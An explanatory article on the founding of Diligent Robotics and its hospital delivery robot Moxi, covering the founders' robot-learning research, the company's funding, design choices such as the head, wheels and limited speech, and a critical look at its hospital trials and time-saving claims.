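# Andrea Thomaz, Vivian Chu and the hospital robot Moxi: the founding of Diligent Robotics

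## How did Thomaz and Chu's university research become a company?

Diligent Robotics, in Austin, Texas, makes Moxi, a robot that fetches and delivers supplies, medications and lab samples for hospital staff. Moxi is a mobile manipulator, meaning it can drive around and handle objects with an arm. Andrea Thomaz, a professor who studied how people teach robots, founded the company with Vivian Chu, her doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Thomaz became chief executive and Chu chief technology officer. Serve Robotics bought the company in January 2026.

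Both founders come from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. Their academic work started from the problem that nobody can program in advance every skill a robot will need in a home or on a hospital ward. The robot has to keep learning after it arrives, and most of the people around it will know nothing about robotics.

### Robots that learn from ordinary people

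Thomaz wrote her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on "socially guided machine learning", the idea that engineers should build learning machines around how people already teach. *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2007) describes an early example, a robot with built-in drives towards novelty and mastery. The robot used reinforcement learning, in which a machine comes to favour actions that have led to a reward. It could learn tasks alone, but a person could also change what it practised by suggesting actions.

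At Georgia Tech, where she ran a laboratory from 2007, Thomaz worked with a humanoid robot called Simon. *Robot affordance learning with human interaction*, a student thesis, describes the kind of comparison that interested her, in which Simon tried out actions on objects by itself and then learned about them with human guidance. Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) treated the right amount of guidance as a design question, because a robot that needs constant help is a burden but one without help wastes time on useless attempts. In another paper that year, *Learning about objects with human teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) reported that a robot named Junior could reduce errors through "transparency", which roughly means letting the teacher see what is going on in the learner. They also noticed that people tend to show a robot the rare, informative things an object can do, which the robot is least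 likely to discover by chance.

Chu based her doctorate on that observation. As a master's student at the University of Pennsylvania, she had heard a guest lecture on how small children explore objects. She wanted robots to play in the same way, with an adult nearby to give "a nudge in the right direction", as she put it in a 2017 Georgia Tech profile, *Vivian Chu Working to Provide Robots Basic Building Blocks for Cognition*.

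### How a robot learned to open a drawer

In *Exploring Affordances Using Human-Guidance and Self-Exploration*, Chu and Thomaz (2015) had a robot called Curi learn five affordances of four household objects: a bread box, a pasta jar, a lamp and a drawer. An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as pulling open a drawer. Chu and Thomaz defined it for the robot as the relationship between an action on an object and the effect that follows. Opening a drawer is harder than pushing it, because the hand has to pull in one particular direction, while pushes from many directions will move it.

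Curi began with two ready-made actions, "move" and "pick". A pick consists of three hand poses: where the hand starts, where it closes and where it ends. Software joins them into a smooth path, which the hand follows at about one centimetre per second. To open the drawer, the robot has to find the right place for each pose.

The first answers came from ten volunteers with no relevant experience, who moved Curi's arm by hand to each pose in turn while giving spoken commands. The researchers told them which action to use and what effect to produce, and gave each of them ten minutes with the drawer. Together, the volunteers made 45 attempts at pulling it open.

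On every attempt, a colour and depth camera recorded the drawer's position, orientation and dimensions. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured the forces and twists on the hand, which matter because a drawer resists in a characteristic way as it opens. The robot also recorded the position of its hand.

Curi then practised alone, trying hand positions close to those the volunteers had shown it. The software took the first demonstration from each of the ten volunteers and computed the average hand position and the variance along each of the three directions in space. It then searched around the average in steps set by the variance. The robot made only small changes where the volunteers had put the hand in nearly the same place, because the position evidently mattered there, and could make larger ones where they had differed. This produced 27 positions, and a further search along the direction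 of the pull brought the total for opening the drawer to 31 attempts.

Someone labelled each attempt a success or a failure by hand. Chu and Thomaz then trained two hidden Markov models, one on the successes and one on the failures. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model of how a series of readings changes over time. To judge a new attempt, the software calculates which model makes the attempt's readings more probable.

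For comparison, Curi also explored without demonstrations, making 100 attempts at each skill. Fewer than half of those attempts found the affordance. The share was much higher when people guided the arm, and it stayed high when the robot practised around their examples. Chu and Thomaz also stressed that unaided exploration took nearly twice as many attempts as all ten volunteers together, but they had set the number at 100 themselves, so the difference in success rates is better evidence. The "unaided" robot did worse even though an expert had given it a good starting position and hand orientation. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the finished models, so it is unclear how reliably Curi could have opened an unfamiliar drawer.

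Chu and Thomaz developed the study further the next year in a conference paper, *Learning object affordances by leveraging the combination of human-guidance and self-exploration*. A related paper, *Learning and grounding haptic affordances using demonstration and human-guided exploration*, focused on touch. The robot starts with a demonstration of success, then gathers more successes and "near misses" to learn how each feels at the wrist. Chu's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Teaching robots about human environments*, added sound. To switch on a lamp with a pull cord, a robot can use sight to find the cord, touch to judge the pull and hearing to detect the click.

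### What the grants paid for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded this work from the laboratory to the first hospital tests. According to *Diligent Robotics*, NSF's profile of the company, Thomaz received a research award in 2008 for experiments with humanoid social robots. Two years later she won a CAREER award, a grant for early-career academics, to study socially guided machine learning. That grant paid for the drawer experiment. Georgia Tech reported that she also led a $426,000 NSF project on robots that learn from demonstrations with the help of cloud computing.

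In 2015, after the CAREER award ended, Thomaz took part in I-Corps, NSF's course for researchers who want to turn their results into products. The course centres on "customer discovery". Georgia Tech says each team must talk to at least 100 potential customers and test its beliefs about what they would buy.

The next funding came from NSF's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which makes grants to companies in phases. WNCG's *Diligent Robotics Brings Socially Intelligent Robots to Healthcare Teams* (2018), an article from Thomaz's research group at the University of Texas at Austin, describes what each grant funded. The first, $225,000 in 2016, paid for a prototype and for feasibility tests at three Austin hospitals. The second, $500,000 in October 2017, went towards further prototypes and longer pilot tests in acute care units.

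Thomaz has given these programmes a good deal of credit. She told NSF that I-Corps set up the commercial plan for the first small-business grant. By her account, the company then built its core technology during six months with the three hospitals. This was interactive machine learning that lets a robot start work quickly in a new place, and it led to some of the company's first patents. She had reason to be generous to her funder, but the patent dates fit her account. The European Patent Office's *Systems, Apparatus, and Methods for Robotic Learning and Execution of Skills* (2023) traces the invention to two US applications of 25 February 2017, between the two grants, although the European patent was not granted until June 2023. The invention recognisably builds on the drawer experiment. A robot identifies markers associated with the objects around it, takes readings from sensors on its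 arm, and uses both to model how to move the arm to act on those objects. Trea's patent listing, *Diligent Robotics, Inc*, shows that the company holds US patents of the same name, with Chu and Thomaz named on them.

In January 2018, private investors put $2.1 million of seed funding, the first substantial money a start-up raises by selling shares, into Diligent Robotics. The venture capital firm True Ventures led the round, which was announced on 10 January, one day after the date Georgia Tech's repository gives for Chu's thesis. The company planned to hire an engineering team, finish an updated prototype and place robots with its first pilot hospitals.

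### When did the company begin?

Published accounts disagree on when Diligent Robotics was founded. *Robot, Hand Me a Scalpel! Diligent Robotics Adds $2.1M to Aid Nurses* (Holley, 2018) and *To prevent nurse burnout, a 35-year-old engineer built a time-saving robot* (Meyer, 2022) both give 2016, while a company press release about a fellowship gives 2017.

The legal record points to an earlier date than either. According to Diligent's audited accounts, included in Serve Robotics' *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, the founders' business began as a Texas limited liability company on 20 November 2015 and became a Delaware corporation on 30 November 2017. In 2015, the year of the I-Corps course, it was called Diligent Droids. The other two years probably reflect later milestones. Thomaz moved to the University of Texas and the first small-business grant came through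 in 2016, and the company became a corporation in 2017. It probably converted, six weeks before the seed round, because venture investors usually want preferred shares, which a corporation can issue. The accounts list several series of preferred shares from the seed stage.

### Why hospitals?

A robot that learns from people could in principle work in many places, but the founders wanted a semi-structured environment, such as a hospital ward, where the layout is known but people and objects keep moving. A factory robot repeats one job in a space that engineers have arranged around it. In a hospital, the stockroom, corridor and nurses' station stay where they are, so a robot can learn a map, but it can't predict whom it will meet. In *Social Smarts for Robots*, which announced True Ventures' investment, the firm's partner Sharma wrote that learning how far away a new bag of intravenous fluid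 is kept is easy, but getting down the corridor without obstructing doctors, nurses and patients is much harder. Thomaz had spent her career on that second problem. She told the technology journalist Evan Ackerman that modelling how people behave in a space was a fundamental skill for such a robot.

Chu had personal reasons too. She had watched her grandparents go into a nursing home and her parents worry about it, she told Meyer, and as a student she already hoped to see robots in care facilities. When the founders started the company, they shadowed nurses on their rounds and saw that the nurses barely had time for a coffee.

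Thomaz says in Ackerman's *Diligent Robotics Bringing Autonomous Mobile Manipulation to Hospitals* (2018) that nurses spend around 30 percent of their time on "hunting and gathering", which means finding supplies and taking them where they are needed. The figure became the company's main argument for Moxi, but its wording has shifted a good deal. Thomaz told WNCG that nurses spend "up to 28%" of their time on "non-value-added labor", a much wider category. New Equipment Digest's *Meet Moxi* (2019) cites the company for an average of 30 percent on "non-care activities". In a statement from the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai, Thomaz narrowed the category again, saying that nurses "can spend" 30 percent of their time fetching and gathering supplies. The American Nurses Association's *CONCERN Implementation Toolkit* gives "up to 33%" for routine tasks.

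The trail to an original study goes cold quickly. Thomaz cited "various studies" to WNCG without naming one, and the nurses' association wrote only that "evidence shows" it. Research that does separate out this kind of work finds much less of it:

| Source | Kind of work | Share of nurses' time |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review | Searching for people, equipment, supplies, medications or information | 6% |
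| *Nurses' Time Allocation and Multitasking of Nursing Activities* | All delegable and non-nursing activities | About 10% |
| *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* | Transport, including moving patients and delivering food | 10.5% |

Nurses themselves reported the 6 percent in Becker's Hospital Review's *6 ways to optimize nurse workload*, apparently in the survey behind McKinsey's *Reimagining the nursing workload*. For *Nurses' Time Allocation and Multitasking of Nursing Activities*, researchers timed nurses at work in the American Midwest. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, a study of rural clinics in Bavaria, takes its figure from earlier research by Lim and colleagues. All three figures include work beyond fetching supplies, yet none is much more than a third of the company's number.

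The 30 percent figure may be defensible for all the work nurses do that doesn't require a nurse, depending on where one draws the line. For fetching and gathering alone, it looks about three times too high, perhaps more. The difference matters commercially because a delivery robot can save only the part of that fetching and gathering time spent on things it can carry. In a 12-hour shift, 30 percent is more than three and a half hours, while 6 percent is about 43 minutes.

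### Poli's first tests

The company's first prototype was Poli, a one-armed robot on a wheeled base. In December 2016 Diligent announced that it would study Poli at Seton Medical Center in Austin, one of the three hospitals in the feasibility tests. Accounts of what the robot could do there differ slightly. Holley, relying on a local television report, lists assembling and delivering supply kits, finding the poles that hold intravenous drips, making safety rounds and checking maintenance stickers on equipment. WNCG reported that Poli could use a floor map to find the supply closet and could put kits together, but was still being trained to find the poles and check the stickers. Ackerman adds that the robot adapted to different tasks when it came to a new hospital, including helping to stock the shelves outside patients' rooms and handling objects in a nursing unit's supply closet. The drawer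 research had aimed at this ability to adapt, but none of the three accounts gives a success rate or the number of times a person had to step in.

Thomaz told Ackerman that nurses in all three hospitals responded in much the same way. They were wary at first and asked whether the robot was going to take their jobs. Once the team explained that it would only run errands, the mood changed to "Wow, that would be fantastic, when are we getting them?" Thomaz is the only source for this, and the nurses were reacting more to a promise than to a working service, since Poli was still a prototype. Still, the company learned from their first question that the robot itself had to make its purpose clear to staff who met it in a corridor with nobody from Diligent there to explain it.

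## Why does Moxi have wheels, one arm and a face?

Diligent Robotics unveiled its Moxi prototype in September 2018, less than eight months after Ackerman wrote about an updated version of Poli. Like Poli, Moxi was a mobile manipulator that fetched supplies, but the company had changed most of the hardware and added a face. Thomaz explained the changes to Ackerman in *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* (2018) and to Johnson in *Moxi is a hospital robot with social intelligence* (2018).

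| Part | Poli | Moxi in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled base | Segway | Fetch F100 |
| Arm | Kinova Jaco | Kinova Jaco, mounted at a different angle |
| Height adjustment | Only the arm moves up and down | The whole torso moves, with arm and head |
| Close-range depth camera | Kinect | Intel RealSense |
| Face | None | LED eyes on a moving head |

### The 2018 hardware

Thomaz said that the biggest constraint in a hospital was the robot's footprint, the floor area its base takes up. Diligent bought its base from Fetch Robotics, and in tests it fitted into every space the company needed. It also came with software for planning routes and avoiding obstacles. Ackerman thought buying the base was reasonable because Diligent was mainly interested in handling objects and working around people. The drawback was that the base couldn't stop at exactly the same spot each time it drove to a shelf.

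Thomaz liked the Jaco arm's safety, compact shape and range of movement. The way it was mounted on Poli had restricted where it could reach, so the company turned it. *HoLLiE C* (2023), a paper on another care robot, lists a two-fingered gripper and seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, for Moxi's arm. Six are enough to place a hand at any position and angle within reach. The seventh lets the elbow swing out of the way, which is useful in a crowded supply closet. The arm is light, so it can't lift much, and Thomaz expected the pilots to reveal jobs that this arm and gripper couldn't do.

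Her published reasons explain the choice of arm better than the decision to fit only one. A second arm would have made the robot more expensive and wider, and one hand is enough to take a packet out of a bin, so the company probably saw little to gain. HoLLiE C has two arms because its designers wanted it to do a wider range of care work. With one arm, Moxi can't hold a container steady while it takes something out.

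The torso stands on a telescoping pillar, which lets the arm reach high shelves and the floor. Poli could also reach both, by sliding its arm up and down, but the pillar takes up less room near people. It also moves the head and arm together, which Thomaz considered important for the robot to feel "socially appropriate".

Hospital units differed so much that Diligent needed several kinds of sensor. The RealSense camera, which the company chose after comparing several models, measures depth at close range. A Velodyne laser scanner covers what the camera in the head can't. Software has to combine readings that differ in scale, resolution and distance. The scanner didn't improve Moxi's appearance much, and Ackerman wrote that it seemed almost an afterthought.

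Buying these parts let a small company put a robot in front of nurses quickly. The Robot Report later praised Diligent for building something hospitals could use straight away instead of trying to perfect a general-purpose humanoid. But the prototype was far from finished. Thomaz told Roberts (2022), in *Interview with Andrea Thomaz*, that it had looked much like the current Moxi but was "completely different" in its reliability.

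### How Moxi picks something up

Suppose a nurse needs a dressing from a bin in the supply room. Moxi drives there using a map, while Fetch's software steers it around obstacles. When it stops, it will be slightly out of place. If the base is two degrees off the intended angle, a hand stretched out 70 centimetres in front of it will be about 2.4 centimetres to one side, enough to miss a small packet.

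Moxi therefore has to use its cameras to correct its position. They detect the object, and software works out where it is relative to the arm. Thomaz said the company was still developing this step, which was meant to make the arm accurate to the millimetre even though the base was not. The gripper then closes on the object. Curi had learned this kind of hand placement from volunteers in the drawer experiment.

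Next, the robot checks whether the grasp worked and tries again if it didn't. Thomaz didn't explain the check, but a common method is to measure how far the fingers have closed, since fingers that meet have nothing between them. Checking can make a mediocre gripper useful. If nine grasps in ten succeed, and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, a robot that detects its failures and retries once will succeed 99 times in 100. In practice the second attempt is often less likely to work, because the packet is still in the same awkward position.

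Finally, Moxi drops the item into a compartment on its base and drives off to deliver it.

Diligent's launch video showed most of this, but Ackerman was cautious about it. He called driving around obstacles and picking items out of bins fairly standard for a mobile manipulator. The company told him that the robot was fully autonomous, but he couldn't see what happened at the other end of the trip, where it would presumably have to move items from its own storage to a shelf. He wondered whether it could even see into that storage. He also warned that such videos always show a robot at its best, though he thought it unfair to expect a prototype to work perfectly.

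Thomaz told him that Moxi needed no help at either end and could grasp objects reliably however they were arranged, but she gave no success rate to support this. She said Moxi would do best with supplies that staff knew several hours ahead they would need, such as those for a patient due from surgery, and that an emergency department would be too unpredictable. Four years later, she told Roberts that her biggest lesson had been how much work it takes to turn a feature that works in a demonstration into one that is ready for daily use, which was much the same gap that had worried Ackerman.

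### Showing people what comes next

The industrial designer Carla Diana had designed the look of Simon, Thomaz's humanoid at Georgia Tech, and the outer shell of Poli. She became Diligent's head of design in 2017 and, by her own account, wrote guidelines for the robot's behaviour as well as designing its body. She gave Moxi soft, rounded forms, and the company made it smaller than Poli so it wouldn't feel like an obstruction in a busy corridor. Thomaz told Olsen, in *'A little bit sci-fi'* (2022), that Moxi was about four and a half feet (1.4 metres) tall because the company didn't want it to be taller than anyone, though it still had to carry a useful load.

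Moxi's head shows people what the robot is about to do. Moxi looks left before it turns left in a corridor, and looks at a door button before pressing it. Moving patterns of LED lights give further hints. This is the "transparency" of Thomaz's laboratory work, now meant for passers-by.

Diligent applied the same idea to the robot's route. It was writing software on top of Fetch's navigation to make Moxi avoid people differently from objects and follow paths that people could read. Roboticists call a movement legible if an onlooker can tell early where it is heading. A robot that moves aside only in the last metre may never hit anyone, but the person walking towards it has to guess which way it will go. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports two studies of people meeting a robot head-on in a hallway. In those studies, showing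 early which side the robot would pass on helped people more than showing its final destination. Moxi's glance to the left gives people this kind of immediate signal.

### Does a turn of the head help?

Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, tested head movements with a different robot, in another laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, where Thomaz was a professor. Before testing the robot, two of the researchers walked straight towards passers-by in a busy student building, sometimes looking where they meant to go and sometimes looking the other way. Encounters ended in a bump, a brush or a hasty sidestep 13 times out of 43 (30 percent) when the researchers looked where they were going, and 36 times out of 73 (49 percent) when they looked the other way.

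For the robot experiment, the researchers built a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide out of office partitions. Each volunteer walked down it once towards a wheeled robot coming the other way. When they were four metres apart, the robot signalled that it would move to its left, and at 2.75 metres it moved. The researchers chose the left because North Americans usually keep right, so anyone who missed the signal would probably step into the robot's path. One group saw a head on a screen turn to the side, and the other saw a strip of LEDs blink like a car's indicator. The researchers counted a conflict if the person and the robot came within a metre of each other.

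All 11 people who saw the lights came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn. The groups were small, partly because the researchers had to exclude 11 of their 38 volunteers, eight of them after a software fault. The difference was still statistically significant, and it supports Thomaz's decision to give Moxi a head that moves.

It also shows that the benefit can be modest, since half the people who saw the head turn still got in the robot's way. Hart and colleagues suspected that a picture of a head on a flat screen is hard to read, so Moxi's solid head may work better. But their volunteers only had to walk, and a nurse thinking about a patient may be less likely to notice the head turn.

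The lights look like the weaker part of Moxi's design, at least for strangers. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that people understood the indicator once they had seen the robot use it while turning. Nurses who pass Moxi every day could learn its lights the same way, but a visitor who meets it once probably won't.

### Keeping expectations low

Thomaz told Johnson that people form an "immediate connection" with something that has eyes, and that she wanted Moxi to be a trusted member of the team. But a face may also mislead people into assuming that the robot has a mind.

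She told Roberts that Moxi has eyes so that people can tell what it is about to handle, but that the company avoided making it look very human because people would then expect human abilities. Almost every new hospital customer asked about some robot from a film, and she had to explain that Moxi was not like that.

She limited its speech for the same reason. Moxi mostly beeps and flashes its lights, and staff give it instructions on a tablet mounted on its front. It has a few stock phrases for when words are simplest, such as "I'm here for a pickup". Thomaz told Olsen that the company didn't want to "over-communicate its intelligence". She had spent years of her academic career on conversation between robots and people, and had learned how hard it was to build and how much people wanted it.

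Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa had already tested this reasoning in *Perceived Robot Capability* (2015). In an online experiment, 186 people each watched two videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. The robot either succeeded or dropped the meal. It also kept silent, warned the actor about its movements, chatted about basketball, or both warned and chatted. The viewers then rated from 1 to 7 how capable the robot would be at 14 physical tasks, such as doing laundry and taking out the trash.

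Talking made the robot seem more physically capable, with an average rating of 4.74 against 4.35 for the silent one. When the robot succeeded, viewers rated the chatty version higher than the one that gave warnings, by 5.59 to 5.18. When it dropped the meal, the order reversed, with the chatty robot scoring 3.93 and the one that gave warnings 4.14. Some viewers said the warnings had made the robot's limits clear, though several found them tiresome.

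The first result supports Thomaz's worry that speech makes a robot seem more capable than it is. The reversal after a failure is weaker evidence, because the gap is small and the researchers noticed it only when they compared the averages. The researchers also measured first impressions from a video, whereas nurses who work with a robot for months will judge it on its deliveries.

Moxi's phrases about pickups and lift stops resemble the warnings in the experiment, but its friendlier habits are more like the chat. In 2018 it said "Hello there" to people in the hall and could show hearts or rainbows in its eyes. Staff evidently enjoy this. In an Arabic-language report on robots for hire, Marshall (2026) describes nurses greeting Moxi with high fives and hugs, and the robot responding with heart-shaped eyes and a beep. The hearts may well help people accept Moxi, but they suggest an affection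 the robot doesn't have, which fits poorly with the aim of not overstating its intelligence.

Limited speech also has a practical drawback. The company was trying out voice input in 2018, but *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) notes that nurses can't give Moxi spoken instructions because it wouldn't understand them. A nurse with both hands full might prefer to talk. Language models have since made conversation much easier to build, so difficulty is no longer a good reason to leave it out. Thomaz's other reason still applies, because talking well doesn't help a robot reach a shelf.

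### Wheels or legs?

By 2026 many robotics companies were building humanoids that walk. Chu defended Diligent's choice of wheels in an interview that Business Insider published on 26 September 2025. According to *AI Employee on Wheels*, a software vendor's summary, she argued that many real jobs, particularly in hospitals, don't require a full humanoid with legs. Diligent preferred wheeled robots that do specific tasks.

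Thomaz defended wheels on safety grounds in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *Do Humanoid Robots Really Need Legs?* (Kelly, 2026). A wheeled robot can stop without having to balance, whereas a legged one could fall on somebody if its power failed. She added that many hospitals are already designed for wheelchairs. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Kelly that legs are "a terrible idea" because they make a robot much more complicated. Kelly notes that constant balancing also uses far more energy.

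The case for legs comes mainly from companies that sell legged robots. Agility Robotics' *Why Humanoid Robots Need Legs* argues that a two-legged robot can climb stairs, step over kerbs and cable covers, and reach high objects while taking up little floor space. The company wants a machine that can go wherever people go, but concedes that wheels are better for moving heavy loads over long, flat surfaces. The humanoid maker 1X used to build a humanoid on wheels, but its founder, Bernt Børnich, told Kelly that the company's legs have improved so much that there is now "no reason not to have legs".

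That claim goes beyond what walking robots could do in early 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked the makers of two leading humanoids, Agility's Digit and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Agility's co-founder, Jonathan Hurst, answered, "Not reliably," and his counterpart at Boston Dynamics didn't think the problem was fully solved either.

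Investors have still preferred robots with legs. Kelly reports that Diligent had raised about $50 million, while Agility had raised $180 million and Figure AI, another humanoid maker, had reached a valuation of $39 billion despite limited use of its robots. Ray attributes this to people assuming that a robot that walks can also climb, jump and run. Thomaz had kept Moxi's face and speech simple to avoid that sort of mistake, which may have cost her company funding.

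Manufacturers have been moving towards wheels, though. In an industry alliance's count of new humanoid models from the first half of 2026, more had wheels (44) than two legs (41) for the first time (cited in Li, 2026). In November 2026, Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* reported an experiment that combined the two, with wheels for flat ground and legs for obstacles.

Wheels suit Moxi's job better than legs. Hospitals have flat floors and lifts so that beds and wheelchairs can move around. Legs would let Moxi climb stairs but add little else, and it could fall in a corridor full of patients. On wheels, Moxi needs a lift to change floors, and it also has to get through closed doors. Thomaz told Olsen that Moxi can use its arm to open doors and ride the lifts.

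## What did hospital trials show, and how did they change the robot?

Diligent began testing Moxi in Texas hospitals in September 2018 and announced the end of testing on 1 October 2019. In *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum interview, Thomaz said the robot had worked for more than 120 days in four hospitals, alongside over 125 nurses and other clinicians. That averages about a month per hospital. Thomaz told Roberts that company staff spent six to eight weeks with each of four nursing units, and that everyone in the company, including engineers and product staff, took turns of a week or two.

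### Why nurses had to see the robot first

The team asked nurses what they would want a robot like Moxi to do. According to Thomaz, the nurses had few good ideas until they had seen it. They then made suggestions, and the company told them which ones were possible. This makes sense, since someone who knows robots only from films can't guess that Moxi can carry a blood sample to the laboratory but can't take a pulse.

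A weakness of this method is that people who have just seen a one-armed delivery robot will mostly suggest jobs for it. The trials could show which errands suited Moxi, but not whether a different machine or another assistant on the ward would have helped nurses more.

Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that the company quickly mocked up any idea that seemed reasonable. It had to rule out a small share of objects because they were too heavy for the arm or too wide for the gripper. It also dropped ideas that only one hospital wanted, such as bringing patients water before their medication, which other hospitals considered "nice to have".

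The first trial took place at Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital Dallas. *Nurses recruit robot helper*, in Health Facilities Management, describes a meet-and-greet in September 2018, followed by a month of work around the clock from October. Nurses caring for patients in isolation could call Moxi to bring supplies, so they did not have to take off their protective gear. The unit's manager, Josh Tippy, told Johnson (2018), in *What Moxi the robot is learning from nurses in Texas*, that he had doubted the robot would be fast enough. But it did much of its work at night, when the corridors were emptier and fewer nurses were there to run errands. He counted its trips to the laboratory among the "biggest saves", because the unit would normally have sent its charge nurse, who runs the shift.

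Diligent had expected Moxi to deal mainly with staff because it stayed out of patients' rooms. Within about two weeks, however, whole families were coming to see the robot on their grandmother's ward. The company added a "social lap" between tasks and replies to greetings such as "hi Moxi". On one walkway in Houston, people taking selfies could delay the robot by 10 or 15 minutes, although a corridor two floors down was always empty. Thomaz admitted that the company still had to find a polite way for Moxi to leave.

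### The nurses' association study

*Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a case study published by the American Nurses Association, is the fullest account of the trials. It covers the three adult hospitals but not the fourth, a children's hospital. The researchers, two professors of nursing informatics in Texas, spent six to eight hours at each site. They asked nurses, patient care assistants and managers what had worked, what hadn't and how Moxi had affected care. Each hospital also filled in a form about its trial.

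| Hospital | Nursing unit | Moxi's main tasks | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Health Presbyterian, Dallas | Neurology, 21 beds | Admission kits, supplies for procedures, water, soiled linen, lab specimens | About 5 minutes "per nurse per patient" |
| University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), Galveston | Medical-surgical, 16 beds | Admission kits, clean and soiled linen, daily supplies, restocking | None given |
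| Houston Methodist | Medical-surgical with heart monitoring, 20 beds | Admission kits, clean linen, daily supplies, fall-risk supplies and signs | Perhaps 3.5 hours a day for the unit |

An admission kit holds the 10 or 12 things that every new patient needs. All three hospitals had Moxi take one to each newly cleaned room, a job that had previously fallen to whoever had time.

The other tasks varied by hospital. In Galveston, Moxi checked selected items in the supply room against minimum stock levels and topped them up. If anything was still short at 7:30 a.m., an email went to the materials department, and about an hour later Moxi went down to collect the order. In Dallas, charge nurses designed two forms to list what each patient would need, and Diligent's engineers used them to program the robot every shift.

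The Houston hospital used Moxi to help prevent falls. Every 30 minutes, it sent Diligent an anonymised report from its patient records. When a patient's risk rose to moderate or high, Moxi brought slippers and a warning bracelet. It also scanned the sign outside the door to check that it matched the record. The hospital reported that every sign was correct within 30 to 45 minutes of a recorded change. This result is useful, but it measures the accuracy of the signs, not the number of falls. The study also gives no earlier rate for comparison, and technical staff helped keep the signs up to date.

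### How much time did Moxi save?

The time savings are hard to interpret. The Dallas hospital didn't say whether its five minutes were saved per shift, per day or per hospital stay, or how the time was measured. The Houston figure comes from Diligent itself, which reported that Moxi completed over 1,150 tasks in a month and "may have saved" staff about 3.5 hours a day. That is roughly 38 tasks a day and five and a half minutes saved per task, which is believable for a walk to a supply room and back.

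However, a completed task saves time only if somebody would otherwise have done it. One manager told Tietze and McBride that linen costs rose during the trial because the unit hadn't been doing the linen changes before. Fresh sheets are good for patients, but in that case Moxi was adding a service rather than saving staff time. The figures also don't subtract the time that staff spent helping to direct the robot.

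Even at face value, a daily saving of 3.5 hours for everyone on a 20-bed unit is modest. Diligent's 30 percent figure implies that one nurse spends about that long fetching and gathering in a 12-hour shift. Galveston might have provided better evidence, because it ran its trial as a formal research study with a usability questionnaire, but the case study includes none of the findings.

### What the staff said

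Tietze and McBride collected 119 comments and grouped them into 33 themes. They report a frequency of 21.2 percent for "positive impact/performance", which is seven of the 33 themes, not a share of the comments. A theme that one nurse mentioned counts as much as one that 20 mentioned, so the percentages can't show how most staff felt. Sixteen themes were classed as positive and 17 as neutral or negative, although the second group includes "We missed Moxi", which seems positive.

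Staff liked having saline flushes, which they use to clear intravenous lines, just outside the room. They also said that they walked less and that no patient went without water. Most nurses said they used the extra time to teach patients and prepare them to go home.

The complaints are more informative about what the robot needed:

- It was slow to get going during the day. The day shift was too chaotic for Moxi to manoeuvre on demand, and staff had to wait until 11 a.m. "for anything to happen".
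- It knew too little. Staff wanted it to have access to doctors' orders and details about the patient.
- The bins had no locks, so they couldn't hold needles or medications.
- Hospital rules kept some small items out of the drawers by patients' rooms, because the expiry date was printed only on the box.
- Some patients suspected that the robot's eyes were recording them.

One person said that Moxi "didn't do any care, just grabbed stuff", which was what the company had built it to do. Another could do the job faster than Moxi, but preferred to leave it to the robot and do something more useful.

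The study has serious limits as evidence for the robot. The association worked with Diligent on it, and the hospitals had chosen to work with the company. They were selected partly for their innovative culture and willingness to test a robot, and partly because they were close to Austin. Each trial lasted about a month, while the robot was still a novelty. Tietze and McBride acknowledge that the project was not designed as a research study and that its results are hard to generalise because the hospitals used different methods. DeepLearning.AI's *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* later reported that the study found reduced feelings of burnout, but Tietze and McBride wrote only that extra time "could help" with burnout.

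Saving time might not help nurses anyway. Richard Booth, a nursing researcher at the University of Western Ontario, warned Tietze and McBride that hospitals could respond by giving each nurse more patients.

### From the supply closet to the pharmacy

The trials led Diligent to concentrate on point-to-point delivery, in which Moxi carries an item from one hospital department to another on request. Moxi could also manage supplies within a nursing unit, but Thomaz told Roberts that bringing things from far away saved nurses much more time.

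The reason is mostly distance. If a nurse needs one minute in total to call and unload the robot, it saves no time on a one-minute walk to the supply closet but nine minutes on a ten-minute trip to the pharmacy. Long trips also take nurses away from patients. *Diligent Robotics raises $3M in seed funding, launches Moxi hospital robot* (Demaitre, 2019) quotes Thomaz as saying that the company would focus first on deliveries that take nurses off the floor, while it continued to improve Moxi's dexterity.

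David Marshall, chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai, told Axios that using Moxi for point-to-point delivery had been successful (*Austin robotics firm set to ramp up production on nurse helpers*, 2022). The hospital's venture arm had invested in Diligent, so he was not a neutral judge. He also appears to be the David Marshall whom Tietze and McBride thank for his part in the Galveston trial.

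UTMB's Angleton Danbury campus needed this service. According to Diligent Robotics' *Moxi Case Study*, the campus had no pneumatic tubes to send specimens to the laboratory, so nurses and technicians carried them by hand, often between floors. UTMB put two Moxis to work there in March 2023, four years after its trial in Galveston (UTMB, 2023).

Point-to-point delivery needed more secure storage. The trial robots had open containers, and Thomaz said this limited what hospitals would let the robots carry, because customers wanted to know who had taken something out. The ban on needles and medications was one of those limits. Diligent replaced the containers with locking drawers and a badge reader, so that only authorised staff can open them. Without this change, the pharmacy could hardly have used the robot.

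### What happened to the arm?

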